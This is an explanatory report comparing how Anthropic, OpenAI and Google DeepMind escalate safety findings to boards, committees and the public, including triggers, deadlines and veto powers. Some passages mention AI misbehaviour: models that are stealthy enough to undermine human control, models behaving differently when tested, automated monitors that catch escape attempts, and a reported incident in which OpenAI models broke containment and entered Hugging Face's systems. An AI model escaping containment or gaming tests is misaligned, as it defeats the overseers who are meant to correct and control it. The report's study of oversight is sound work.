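# Escalation and notification rules in AI developers' safety frameworks

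## What safety frameworks are and whom they require to be told

A safety framework is a published policy in which an AI developer says how it will look for the most severe risks of its most capable models and what it will do when it finds them. These risks are chiefly help with biological and chemical weapons, large-scale cyberattacks, and AI systems that speed up AI research or escape human control. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers only harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy, and Google DeepMind calls its own the Frontier Safety Framework.

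Much of the text in safety frameworks is technical, but they also include procedural rules for who must be told of a dangerous finding, who decides what to do about it, and how soon.

### The if-then rule

In most frameworks, the developer promises to have certain safeguards in place before going further if a model reaches a capability threshold, meaning a described level of dangerous ability. These safeguards include filters that block dangerous requests, limits on who may use the model, and protection against theft of the model's weights, the numerical values that make up a trained model.

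OpenAI sets two thresholds, High and Critical, for each kind of danger it tracks. In biology and chemistry, a model reaches High if it gives novices (people with a basic technical background) meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools of 2021. OpenAI must then secure the model to a matching standard, and must have protections against misuse before releasing it outside the company. A model reaches Critical if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could carry out the full process of making a biological threat without human help. OpenAI promises to then halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. It first placed a model at Critical in September 2026, for Astra's cybersecurity abilities, as *Path to Astra* announced.

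Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), in its May 2025 version, committed the company not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophe unless its protections kept the risk at an acceptable level. Since February 2026, Anthropic has separated what it will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends to the whole industry. The version in force, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), still commits the company to keep or improve its existing protections for a model that could significantly help people with undergraduate-level science knowledge make chemical or biological weapons. For a model that could automate the work of large research teams, the strictest standards are recommendations, and Anthropic states that it cannot commit to them alone.

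Applying the if-then rule takes human judgment. OpenAI runs automated tests with cutoffs fixed in advance, but it treats a result beyond the cutoff only as a sign that the model may have reached the threshold. It then judges all the available evidence to decide whether the model has reached the threshold and whether the safeguards are sufficient. Anthropic, which has moved further from fixed tests, asks for a "strong argument" that the risk is contained and concedes that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment. A framework's effect therefore depends a great deal on who makes these judgments and who learns of them in time to object.

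### Where the frameworks came from

According to OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026), METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, first proposed safety frameworks. Anthropic published the first one in September 2023. OpenAI followed in December 2023 with a trial version of its Preparedness Framework, which already required a technical team to send regular reports to a Safety Advisory Group. Google DeepMind published its first framework in May 2024.

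Later that month the British and South Korean governments hosted an AI summit in Seoul, where sixteen companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each company promised to publish a framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, defining thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless the company reduced it. If no safeguard could keep the risk below the threshold, the company would not develop or deploy the model. The companies also promised to explain publicly how they were carrying this out, and to share more detail with trusted outsiders, including their home governments. The commitments are voluntary and carry no penalty. In its update on its voluntary commitments for the Paris summit, OpenAI (2025) cited its Safety Advisory Group and a new board committee as its means of oversight.

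*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research institute GovAI, reports that eleven companies had joined Anthropic in adopting a framework of this kind by early 2026. It adds that the frameworks served as a foundation for California's frontier AI law (SB 53), New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act, so some of what began as promises now has legal force. As a result, OpenAI and Anthropic each have a separate compliance document. OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework to meet the Californian and European requirements, and keeps the Preparedness Framework for its own approach, which can go beyond what the law demands.

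Developers keep revising their frameworks. Anthropic's policy reached version 3.4 in July 2026. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework dates from April 2025, and the company was preparing another version in August 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

### The bodies a safety question can reach

At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) is the staff member responsible for carrying out the safety policy. The RSO interprets the policy, approves relevant decisions to develop or deploy models, checks major contracts against it, and receives reports from staff who suspect a breach. The RSO and the chief executive also approve Anthropic's Risk Reports, the assessments of its models' risks that it must publish every three to six months. The board of directors is above both of them. Some of its members are elected by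 the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic. According to Anthropic's public log of policy changes (Anthropic, 2026), the Trust has been able to request an outside review of a Risk Report since April 2026, and Anthropic needs its approval for the choice of reviewers.

Anthropic must give at least 200 of its employees each final Risk Report without redactions, which makes it harder for a few executives to keep an unwelcome finding to themselves. Staff who suspect a breach can report it to people other than the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), including at least one executive who does not work under the RSO.

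OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG), which the company describes as a cross-functional team of internal safety leaders, reviews test results and safeguards. It makes recommendations to what the framework calls OpenAI Leadership, meaning the chief executive or a person the chief executive designates. Leadership decides on launches, and it also appoints the group's chair and appoints its members to one-year terms.

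The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) is more independent. It is a committee of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. O'Brien (2025), in *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*, reported that the committee had four members and that Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, chaired it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had left the committee the year before. The attorneys general of California and Delaware made Kolter's oversight a central part of the agreements under which they let OpenAI restructure in October 2025. A further body, the board of OpenAI Ireland Limited, oversees the risks that EU law covers.

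Google DeepMind relies on review councils. The February 2025 version of its framework named three, all made up of insiders: its own AGI (artificial general intelligence) Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust and Compliance Council.

A developer may notify government bodies, such as California's Office of Emergency Services and the European Commission's AI Office, because it promised to or because a law requires it to.

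### To inform, to consult, to obtain approval, to submit to a veto

A body's power to act when it receives a question matters as much as which body receives it. Summaries of the frameworks often fail to distinguish four different duties.

To inform someone is to tell them about a decision without giving them any power over it. Anthropic's board and the LTBT are informed in this sense when the chief executive and the RSO approve a Risk Report, because the two must then promptly share the report with both bodies, along with their decisions and the internal feedback. Although the decision has already been made, the notice still has some value because a board that dislikes what it reads can use its ordinary powers, up to replacing the chief executive.

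Consulting a body means asking for its views before making a decision, without being bound by them. Anthropic's board approves changes to the company's policy "in consultation with the LTBT" (Long-Term Benefit Trust). OpenAI's leadership can likewise reject the advice of its Safety Advisory Group. It can also decide without the group's participation, so the group cannot, as OpenAI puts it, "filibuster".

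A duty to obtain approval means that nothing may go ahead until someone agrees. Anthropic's chief executive and RSO normally approve its Risk Reports. But when the case for going ahead depends heavily on marginal risk, the risk that Anthropic's models add to what other developers' models already pose, the board and the LTBT must explicitly approve the report. A single sentence can require both consultation and approval. In choosing outside reviewers, Anthropic must "consult with the Board and obtain the approval of the LTBT", so the LTBT can block a choice but the board can only advise. For changes to the policy, Anthropic must consult the LTBT and obtain the board's approval.

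A decision-maker who is subject to a veto can proceed without approval but must stop if the veto holder objects. OpenAI's board holds a veto, since it may reverse a decision by leadership or impose a different course.

It is less clear whether the Safety and Security Committee can veto a release by itself. O'Brien reported that the committee has the authority to halt releases, but in the same article Kolter described an ability to "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met". Under the April 2025 framework, the committee can review decisions and demand information, but the power to reverse decisions belongs to the full board. Kolter declined to say whether the committee had ever halted or changed a release. A veto can be used only if whoever holds it learns of the launch in time, and OpenAI's framework sets no deadline for telling the board or the committee.

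### The five parts of a rule

An escalation rule sends a safety question to someone with more authority inside the company, while a notification rule requires the company to tell someone inside or outside it. Both kinds of rule have five parts. The trigger is the event or finding that starts the duty, and the recipient is the person or body who must be told. The third and fourth parts are the deadline and the required content of the notice. The fifth is whether the company may keep training, using or selling the model while the recipient considers the notice.

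Three existing rules, taken apart in this way, differ a good deal in how complete they are.

| Part | Anthropic: a riskier model in internal use | Anthropic: a breach of the policy | OpenAI: a fast-moving risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Anthropic determines that a model it uses internally could pose risks of sabotage or automated research well beyond those of any model it has publicly analysed | Anthropic substantiates a staff report and finds a material safety risk | A risk of severe harm develops rapidly, for example because the company's understanding of a model's safety changes |
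| Recipient | The public | The board; a public notice is optional | The Safety Advisory Group, whose chair coordinates with leadership |
| Deadline | 30 days from the determination | "Promptly" | "Urgently" |
| Content | An analysis of that model's risks | Unspecified, though Anthropic must document the report and its findings | A report, with no particular contents for urgent cases |
| Meanwhile | No condition on continued use | "Appropriate and proportional" corrective action | Immediate reaction "as needed" |

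Only one of the three has a deadline that an outsider could check. Words such as "promptly" allow for emergencies in which nobody can predict how long an investigation will take, but they also make it hard to show that a company was late.

How much a slow notice matters depends on what the company can do in the meantime. Anthropic's 30-day rule lets the company keep using the model internally for the whole period, so the public may be exposed to the risk for weeks before learning of it. OpenAI's rule for the Critical threshold, by contrast, requires the company to stop development until it has specified adequate safeguards, so any delay in specifying them holds up its own work.

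## What triggers an escalation and when the clock starts

Seven kinds of event can trigger a duty to escalate or notify under the frameworks now in force. The table gives one clause for each, from Anthropic's policy, OpenAI's two frameworks and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, April 2026). Google DeepMind calls its capability thresholds Critical Capability Levels (CCLs).

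| Trigger | Clause | What the developer must then do | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability finding | OpenAI: "Determine that the capability threshold has been crossed" | The Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards | None stated |
| Early-warning threshold | Google DeepMind: "When a model reaches an alert threshold for a CCL" | Assess how close the model is to the CCL and form a response plan | None stated |
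| Fixed calendar | Anthropic: "We will publish a Risk Report every 3-6 months" | Publish the report | 3 to 6 months |
| Material change | Google DeepMind: "meaningful new capabilities or material increases in performance" | Decide whether the new version needs a full assessment | None stated |
| Internal deployment | Anthropic: "Within 30 days of determining that we have an internally deployed model" that is much riskier | Publish an analysis of its risks | 30 days |
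| Incident | OpenAI: "Once a potential AI safety incident is identified" | Judge its severity and notify internal teams | None stated |
| Noncompliance | Anthropic: a report that is substantiated and "involves a material safety risk" | Notify the board | "Promptly" |

Only two of the seven clauses give a number of days or months.

### Capability findings and early warnings

OpenAI staff compile the results of the automated tests into a Capabilities Report and submit it to the Safety Advisory Group. The group can decide whether the model has crossed a threshold or ask for deeper research, such as laboratory studies or attempts by human experts to draw out dangerous behaviour. OpenAI sets no time limit on this research. Since a model at the High level needs safeguards before release, a slow decision will often delay OpenAI's own launch. The company also promises to start work on safeguards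 once a model "appears likely to cross a capability threshold", without waiting for the formal finding.

Google DeepMind devotes more of its procedure to the period before a finding. Its early-warning evaluations test a model on the threats the company has identified and estimate how far the model is from a CCL. The company sets an alert threshold below each CCL, which may draw on test results, expert opinion or other information. The threshold must be low enough that models cannot go from below it to the CCL between two full assessments. How low it must be depends on how fast models are improving, and Google DeepMind says it may test more often or move the threshold if progress is using up the safety margin.

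When a model reaches the alert threshold, the company assesses how close it is to the CCL, with outside experts if needed, and draws up a response plan. Most plans will consist mainly of safeguards. But if the company judges that the risk is still acceptable and the model is far from the CCL, the plan may include revising the alert threshold. This is sensible when a test turns out to have been too easy, but it means an alert can lead to a new threshold without any new safeguards.

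Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists a model that had crossed an alert threshold without reaching either of the two cyber levels then in Google DeepMind's framework. The threshold was for the level concerning help with cyberattacks, and the company had tested the model with eight challenges covering reconnaissance, building tools, using tools and avoiding detection.

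Version 3.1 added Tracked Capability Levels, which mark abilities that could cause significant but not severe harm. These levels have their own safeguards and reviews, and the company also uses early-warning evaluations to test for them. One level covers models that are so stealthy and aware of their situation that Google DeepMind could not rule out that they would significantly undermine human control without further safeguards. Once a model reaches this level, the company must assess the remaining risk "periodically", but the framework gives no interval. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, has separate assessments for critical and tracked levels.

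### Changed models, internal use and breaches

A finding about a model can go out of date when the developer trains the model further or uses it differently. Google DeepMind checks for this after each round of post-training, the training that follows a model's main training run. It looks at the new version's size, origin and scores on general benchmarks, and may run shortened early-warning evaluations. The company does a full assessment if the new version is materially more capable and it believes the increase could undermine its reasons for accepting the risk.

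OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also applies again when the company changes how people can use an existing model by letting customers fine-tune it, releasing its weights or adding significant features, if the earlier reports no longer reasonably apply as a result. For models under the EU's AI Act, the Frontier Governance Framework also requires OpenAI to update the published model report once it has "reasonable grounds to believe" that its basis for accepting the model's risks has been materially undermined. OpenAI gives three examples: further training that materially changes the model's abilities, riskier uses or integrations, and a serious incident.

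OpenAI also writes that it "may from time to time" run lighter evaluations at what it calls trigger points, to learn whether a model needs more safeguards or an updated report. These points include the release of an updated model and any reason to believe that a model's risks have materially changed. The evaluations are optional, so skipping one would not breach the framework.

Internal use is harder for outsiders to see, and the three developers treat it differently. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers significant agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) used only internally if they substantially advance the frontier of capability. At Google DeepMind, if a model has reached one of the company's levels for AI research or misalignment, employees may not use it for high-risk work, such as automating AI research or building internal security infrastructure, until the responsible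 body has reviewed the remaining risk and found it acceptable. This rule needs no deadline because the work cannot start without the review. Anthropic's 30-day rule instead requires publication after the fact.

OpenAI can learn of incidents through automated monitoring, employees, users, regulators or the press. Staff then follow an internal response plan to decide whether the event is a safety incident, how severe it is and which teams they must notify. The framework itself sets no time limit in hours or days, though the law sets deadlines for reporting some incidents to governments.

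In addition to the prompt notice for breaches of its policy, Anthropic must update the board every quarter on reports of possible noncompliance, "whether substantiated or not". The board should therefore hear of a report within about three months, even if the investigation is slow or finds nothing. OpenAI promises to investigate reported breaches and correct those it confirms, but its noncompliance clause does not require it to tell the board.

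### The fixed calendars

Periodic duties apply whether or not anyone has found anything.

| Interval | Developer | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| Quarterly | Anthropic | Update the board on reports of possible noncompliance |
| 3 to 6 months | Anthropic | Publish a Risk Report |
| 6 months | OpenAI | Decide whether to update the model reports for its most capable models |
| 12 months | OpenAI | Assess whether the Frontier Governance Framework is adequate |
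| 12 months | Google DeepMind | Review its framework and its own adherence to it |
| About a year | Anthropic | Commission an outside review of whether it followed its main procedures |

Anthropic's Risk Reports describe the company's models and actions as of a coverage date, which can be no more than 30 days before publication. The company introduced the coverage date in July 2026 so that it could write more thorough reports without having to include last-minute developments. As a result, a report with a coverage date of 1 June that appears on 1 July need not include a model that staff start using on 2 June. The next report could come as late as 1 January, almost seven months after staff started using the model.

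Two further rules are meant to fill such gaps. One is the 30-day rule for riskier internal models. The other requires Anthropic to publish a risk analysis of any model it publicly releases and determines to be significantly more capable than any model whose risks it has publicly analysed. It must do so without waiting for the next Risk Report.

OpenAI's six-month duty is weaker than it first appears, because it is a duty to decide and not to publish. OpenAI will consider an update unnecessary in any of three cases:

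- the model's capabilities have not materially changed since the last update;
- the company plans to release a more capable model in less than a month;
- the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

The second exception avoids work on a report that a newer model would soon make outdated. But it depends on a planned release, and the framework has no provision for what happens if that release is delayed.

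### Clocks that start with a determination

Three things usually happen before a developer acts on a risk. The model acquires a dangerous ability, or staff begin to use the model in a dangerous way. Evidence of this then reaches someone in the company. The company then determines that the evidence meets the standard in its framework. These events can be weeks or months apart, and many of the developer's duties begin only once it has made that determination.

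The effect is clearest in Anthropic's 30-day rule. Suppose its staff begin using a new model internally on 1 March, and the model poses a far greater risk of sabotage than any the company has publicly analysed. If Anthropic determines this on 1 May, it must publish an analysis by 31 May, 91 days after the model went into use. If it determines this on 1 July, the analysis is due by 31 July, after 152 days. Anthropic would meet its deadline by publishing on the due date in either case, but the public would learn of the same risk two months later in the second. Outsiders can't check whether Anthropic met the deadline unless they know the date of the determination, which the policy does not require it to publish.

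A developer can start the clock sooner by accepting weaker evidence, as OpenAI did with its Astra model. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that, after several days of tests, it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. It then extended its monitoring requirement from reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and evaluations to all uses of Astra with access to tools. OpenAI announced the firm finding on 1 September. If the duty had depended on that finding, the extra monitoring could have started 25 days later.

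An automated monitoring system can start a clock without any human judgement. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), automated detectors examine a model's activity, and the company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something concerning. If the system identifies a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Slow deliberation therefore leads to a pause, whereas under Anthropic's rule it leads to a later deadline. The approach suits events that software can recognise, such as an attempt to get out of a restricted environment, but no detector can report that a model's overall risk "significantly" exceeds that of its predecessors.

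### Whether a developer can delay its own deadline

A critic can object that a deadline of this kind starts only when the company itself makes the decision that triggers it. Anthropic's policy sets no time limit for deciding whether an internal model is riskier than earlier ones. A company that is busy, or would prefer not to tell competitors what it has built, could delay that decision without breaking a rule. This could happen even in good faith, because a team can always find a reason to run one more test. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis of that company's framework, raises a related concern that the framework relies on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

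The main defence is that a risk has no obvious start date. Someone has to compare the new model with earlier ones, weigh test results that may conflict and consider the safeguards around it. Google DeepMind concedes that its own assessments "will often involve some level of subjective analysis". If the clock started at first internal use, staff would have to write reports on every experimental model, though the great majority pose no new danger. Short deadlines can also make testing less useful. In 2024 Anthropic lengthened an earlier testing interval from three months to six because, by its account, the shorter one had led teams to favour frequent tests over more thorough ones.

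This explains why a company needs time to reach a finding, but not why the time should be unlimited. Defenders can add that fixed deadlines limit the delay, since a Risk Report is due within six months whether or not the company has reached a finding. This is a good answer for publicly released models, because each report must cover every model that is public as of its coverage date.

The reporting calendar is much weaker for internal models. Under Anthropic's rules, a Risk Report must include an internal model only if the company has determined, by the time of publication, that it poses significantly greater risks than the models in earlier reports. Whether the model must be included therefore depends on the same judgement as the 30-day rule. In the example above, suppose the next Risk Report is due on 1 August and Anthropic makes its determination on 2 August. The report can leave the model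 out, and the separate analysis is due on 1 September, 184 days after staff began using the model.

The policy makes one exception by counting any internal model that Anthropic is deploying for "large-scale, fully autonomous research" as riskier for the purposes of a Risk Report. Whether a model is doing such research is largely a factual question, and many employees could observe the answer, so the company would find it hard to put the question off. The clause that sets the 30-day deadline uses nearly the same test of greater risk but does not include this rule.

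Other rules make a long delay embarrassing but don't prevent it. In each Risk Report, Anthropic must describe how it made any decisions to deploy riskier models internally since the last report and discuss whether those decisions still appear reasonable. Employees who think a determination is overdue can report a possible breach, but they would struggle to show a breach because the determination has no deadline. The yearly outside review could confirm that an analysis appeared within 30 days of a determination, but it covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so it is poorly suited to assessing whether the determination should have come sooner.

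OpenAI's "reasonable grounds to believe" trigger would be harder to postpone, because it depends on the evidence a company has rather than the conclusion it has drawn. An outsider with access to the records could argue that the grounds existed in April even if the company acted on them only in July. But OpenAI sets no deadline in days. It promises to update the model report "as appropriate" after it completes a risk assessment. Combining OpenAI's trigger with Anthropic's 30 days would leave less room for delay than either company's present rule, but some of the resulting analyses would turn out to be unnecessary.

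## How a safety question reaches the board or trust

At Anthropic, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) usually learn of a safety decision after the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) have made it. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can halt releases, but the company's published framework does not require anyone to tell the committee about a particular launch. Executives decide most safety questions at both companies, so the overseers' influence depends largely on when they learn of those questions.

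### Anthropic's route for a Risk Report

Anthropic sends its main safety decisions to its overseers through the Risk Report. Version 3.4 of its policy sets out these steps.

| Step | Who takes part | Their role | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft | Anthropic's subject-matter experts | Assess the risks and write the report | None |
| Feedback | Staff, and usually trusted outside experts | Consulted | None |
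| Decision | Chief executive and RSO | Approve | None |
| Notice | Board and LTBT | Informed | "Promptly" |
| Exception for marginal risk | Board and LTBT | Approve | None |

During the feedback step, staff look for weak methods, gaps in the analysis and claims that need more evidence. The drafters may revise the report in response. The feedback goes with the report to the two executives and then to the board and the LTBT, which can read the staff's objections alongside the executives' conclusion. The executives also receive any comments from outside experts, but the policy does not require them to pass those on.

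The chief executive and the RSO decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and what to do about "any downstream deployment or development plans", so one approval can affect several later launches. Anthropic does not publish a Risk Report with each new model, and between reports the RSO approves the relevant deployment decisions. The policy does not require the RSO to notify the board or the LTBT of each of these approvals. When Anthropic publishes a separate risk analysis of a new model, the board and the LTBT can read it, but Anthropic must send them a decision and the staff's feedback only for Risk Reports.

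### When the board and the trust must approve

The exception covers decisions that depend heavily on marginal risk. Suppose Anthropic's newest model would help a criminal group break into hospital networks, and two rivals already sell models that give similar help with weaker filters. The model is dangerous when judged alone, but withholding it would protect few hospitals because the group could use a rival's model. Such an argument could lead Anthropic to release a model whose risks it would otherwise consider too high.

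Anthropic has two tests for such arguments. The first applies if the company judges that AI systems like its own pose a high risk across the industry, and it relies even partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead. The Risk Report must then cover four further subjects:

- how Anthropic's models and protections compare with those of its competitors;
- how this comparison affected the risk assessment;
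- any benefits of keeping the existing models or developing more capable ones;
- what the company did to warn the public and encourage regulation.

Under the second test, the overseers must approve the decision only if marginal risk plays "a major role" in it, a term the policy does not define. The RSO, who normally shares the final decision, is also responsible for judgment calls on how to interpret the policy, and so may judge whether the board and the LTBT must approve. Those two bodies could dispute that judgment, since the report has to explain how the comparison with competitors affected the assessment. But if the executives have treated the case as an ordinary one, the overseers will receive the report only after the decision.

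The exception makes sense because arguments from marginal risk are easy to abuse. Almost any leading developer can point to a more careless rival. If several developers accept the argument, each one's release gives the others a reason to go ahead. Trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic are better placed to resist such arguments than executives under pressure to keep up with competitors.

*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi's commentary on version 3.0, listed the "veto points" that executives, the board and the LTBT hold over big advances in capability among the commitments that seemed to matter most. This describes the marginal-risk rule well but overstates the board's and the LTBT's power in ordinary cases. Under version 3.4, executives can approve a large advance in capability on their own if they conclude, without considering what competitors are doing, that the safeguards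 are strong enough. The commentary also concludes that the policy rests on trust, because Anthropic can change it at any time. However, the executives cannot make such changes alone, because the board must approve them.

OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released, without comparable protections, a model that reaches OpenAI's High or Critical level. It must first judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the change publicly and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's. OpenAI's framework does not require any special board approval for such a change, whereas Anthropic's rule on marginal risk requires additional people to agree.

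### The trust's briefings and outside reviews

The trustees may know about a model well before they receive a Risk Report on it. Anthropic must regularly brief the LTBT on model training, capability tests, safeguards and risk analyses. According to Anthropic's log of policy changes, version 3.2 made these briefings a formal requirement in April 2026. The policy does not set how often they must take place or require one before any particular decision. It also does not require similar briefings for the board, although directors can ask for information in the ordinary course of their work.

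The trustees can request an outside review of the whole Risk Report or of some sections, and the review can be public or private. Anthropic must choose a reviewing organisation that has no financial interest in the company. The people doing the review, and their superiors, must also have no financial interest in Anthropic and no close personal relationships with anyone who works there. Reviewers should also know how tests of dangerous abilities can mislead, for example when a model behaves differently because it is being tested.

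Anthropic must give the reviewers a version of the report that omits only what the company has to withhold to comply with the law or preserve its legal rights. The reviewers assess whether the report contains enough information, how strong its reasoning is and whether the public redactions are reasonable. They also set out any disagreements with the report's main claims and recommend ways to reduce the risk.

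Under the timetable, this review comes after the executives' decision. Anthropic must send the report to the reviewers within a week of submitting it to the board and the LTBT, and will ask the reviewers to comment publicly within 30 days of receiving it. If the executives approve a report on 1 March and it goes to the board and the LTBT on 3 March, the reviewers must have it by 10 March. Anthropic would then ask for their comments by 9 April at the latest, 39 days after the decision. If the trustees ask for a review only after reading the report, finding suitable reviewers could add to the delay. Anthropic says it will try to work toward finishing outside reviews before the board and the LTBT begin theirs, and that it may later make this a requirement.

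The policy does not suspend the use of a model during a review, and Anthropic does not have to follow the reviewers' recommendations. A public review can still put pressure on the company, because the reviewers may publish their concerns about the report or Anthropic's conduct as long as they protect confidential information. A private review would inform the trustees without creating that pressure.

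Anthropic must also arrange an outside review, even without a request from the LTBT, if a report covers a model that the company believes has crossed its threshold for automating AI research and the public version leaves out so much that readers could not meaningfully judge whether they agree with its conclusions. The RSO, the chief executive, the board and the LTBT can each decide that the redactions are this extensive, so the executives cannot avoid a review just by calling them minor. The company alone decides whether the model has crossed the threshold.

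### How suspected breaches reach the board

An employee's report of a possible breach can reach Anthropic's board even if executives don't agree that it is serious. If executives wrongly dismiss a report, the directors should still see it in the next quarterly update and be able to ask why.

Complaints about the RSO reach Anthropic's board more directly, because at least one of the people who receive them must be a board member. Employees can make any of these reports anonymously, and the company promises to protect them from retaliation. In March 2026, Anthropic published a revised reporting policy that adds channels and lets employees ask informally whether something might be a breach. Informal questions may reveal problems sooner, since employees do not first have to accuse anyone of breaking a rule.

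The safety policy requires the company to send these notices to the board, but does not require it to send them to the LTBT. The trustees may hear of a breach in a briefing or from a director, but neither the quarterly nor the prompt notice guarantees that they will.

Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, reported in September that OpenAI was rolling out a new internal process for reporting safety issues.

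### OpenAI's advisers, leaders and committee

Before OpenAI launches a model at the High or Critical level, the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) receives a Safeguards Report in addition to the Capabilities Report. The Safeguards Report lists the ways in which the model could cause severe harm, the protections against each, the evidence that they work and the risk that remains. OpenAI gives the group three options after it has read both:

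- recommend deployment, because it is confident that the safeguards are sufficient;
- ask for further tests of the safeguards;
- find the safeguards insufficient and recommend stronger ones or different conditions for the launch.

OpenAI's leadership consults the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) but makes the final decision, including whether to accept any remaining risk. Under the framework, the SAG's recommendations should be "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible". The SAG has more authority over some earlier questions. It approves the threat models, which describe how a dangerous ability could lead to harm, and has the final say on whether the framework covers a model when staff are unsure.

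Under the framework, the SSC "will be given visibility into processes". This could mean the committee receives the papers for every launch, or only a general account of how launches work. The committee can demand reports, but this power is of little use for problems it has not heard about.

Not For Private Gain (2026), a critical assessment by lawyers at Encode AI and Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, explains that OpenAI's restructuring agreements with the two attorneys general let the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) require protective measures, up to halting a release. The agreements also include a contractual right to approve the company's actions on safety and security. The committee can therefore probably stop a release without the full board.

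OpenAI has not published the contract or explained which actions it counts as safety and security decisions, so outsiders cannot tell whether, for example, the company needs the committee's approval before it restarts a large training run or tests an unreleased model's hacking abilities. The Preparedness Framework is older than the restructuring and does not mention the approval right. A new version is planned, but it is not among the posts from 7 October to 9 November 2026 on OpenAI's *Safety* news page.

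The best public evidence of how the committee works comes from its chair, Zico Kolter, who testified in May 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Not For Private Gain quotes Kolter as saying that the committee had formally requested model delays twice, and that on many other occasions its requests for information or data before a final review had also led to a delay. Kolter said the company had not pushed back. The committee has therefore sometimes been involved before a release, although the framework does not guarantee this. The public does not know which models it delayed, for how long or why.

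The same critics doubt that the committee has the resources to oversee OpenAI closely. Its members are part-time, and the critics found no public evidence that the OpenAI Foundation has any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. They also point out that nobody has said whether OpenAI told the committee about earlier containment failures before its models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026.

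Another concern is that the two boards have nearly the same members. In September 2026, Kolter was the only director of the nonprofit who did not also sit on the company's board, though the restructuring agreements give the SSC's chair the right to observe that board's meetings. The overlap lets directors use what they learn in one role when they act in the other. But it also means that most of the nonprofit's directors may be overseeing plans they have already supported as directors of the company. To reduce this conflict, the company's charter requires its directors to consider only OpenAI's mission, and not shareholders' financial interests, in safety and security decisions.

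#### Urgent cases and the Irish board

The clause on fast-moving risks in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out how an urgent question reaches the executives, but it does not mention the SSC or the board, which oversee them. The SSC could still use its general powers if it learned of the emergency another way.

The board of OpenAI Ireland Limited has a separate role because the company is the legal provider of OpenAI's most capable models in the European Union and is responsible for complying with the EU's code of practice. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework does not describe what this board receives before a launch or whether it can stop one. It refers readers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework for more detail on launch decisions, but that appendix sets out the roles of the SAG, leadership and the SSC and does not mention the Irish board.

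The Frontier Governance Framework is clearer about changes to its own text. OpenAI must present material updates to the SSC and the Irish board "for oversight", and publish the changes and its reasons within 30 days of the update. This wording requires OpenAI to inform the two bodies but not to get their approval.

### The routes compared

Google DeepMind must review high-risk internal uses before they start, so its review comes earlier than Anthropic's notice to its board. But the three councils that Google DeepMind named in its February 2025 framework consisted of insiders, so its approval is not necessarily independent.

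| Decision | Who decides | Whom they must inform, consult or ask | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: ordinary Risk Report | Chief executive and RSO | Inform the board and LTBT afterwards | "Promptly" |
| Anthropic: marginal risk plays a major role | Board and LTBT, in addition to the executives | Obtain approval from both bodies | None |
| OpenAI: launch under the Preparedness Framework | Leadership | Consult the SAG; the SSC has "visibility", and an approval right whose scope is not public | None |
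| OpenAI: fast-moving risk | Leadership | Ask the SAG for an urgent review | "Urgently" |
| Google DeepMind: high-risk internal use | The responsible review body | Obtain that body's approval before the work starts | None; the work must wait |

None of these rules gives a deadline in days for telling an independent overseer.

### Whether overseers should hear before a decision

The argument against telling overseers after a decision is that they can act only on what they know, and once executives have decided, the main thing overseers can still do is reverse the decision. Reversing a decision is much harder than changing a plan, so a board or trust that hears late will let some decisions stand that it would have changed if it had heard earlier.

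The first premise is hard to dispute, and the second is true of most launches. Before a launch, a director who doubts a test result can ask for another test, a narrower group of users or a two-week delay. Such modest requests can work: Kolter testified that questions from the committee were enough to delay some models. After a launch, the same doubt has to be strong enough to justify restricting or withdrawing a product that people already use.

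Whether the third premise holds depends on the kind of decision. A company that runs a model on its own servers can restrict access within hours, though its customers may have built products on the model. A company cannot recall a model whose weights it has published, and withdrawing any model cannot undo harm it has already caused. Stopping internal work can also be expensive. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused some of its research computing and rebuilt its test environments, which it said brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

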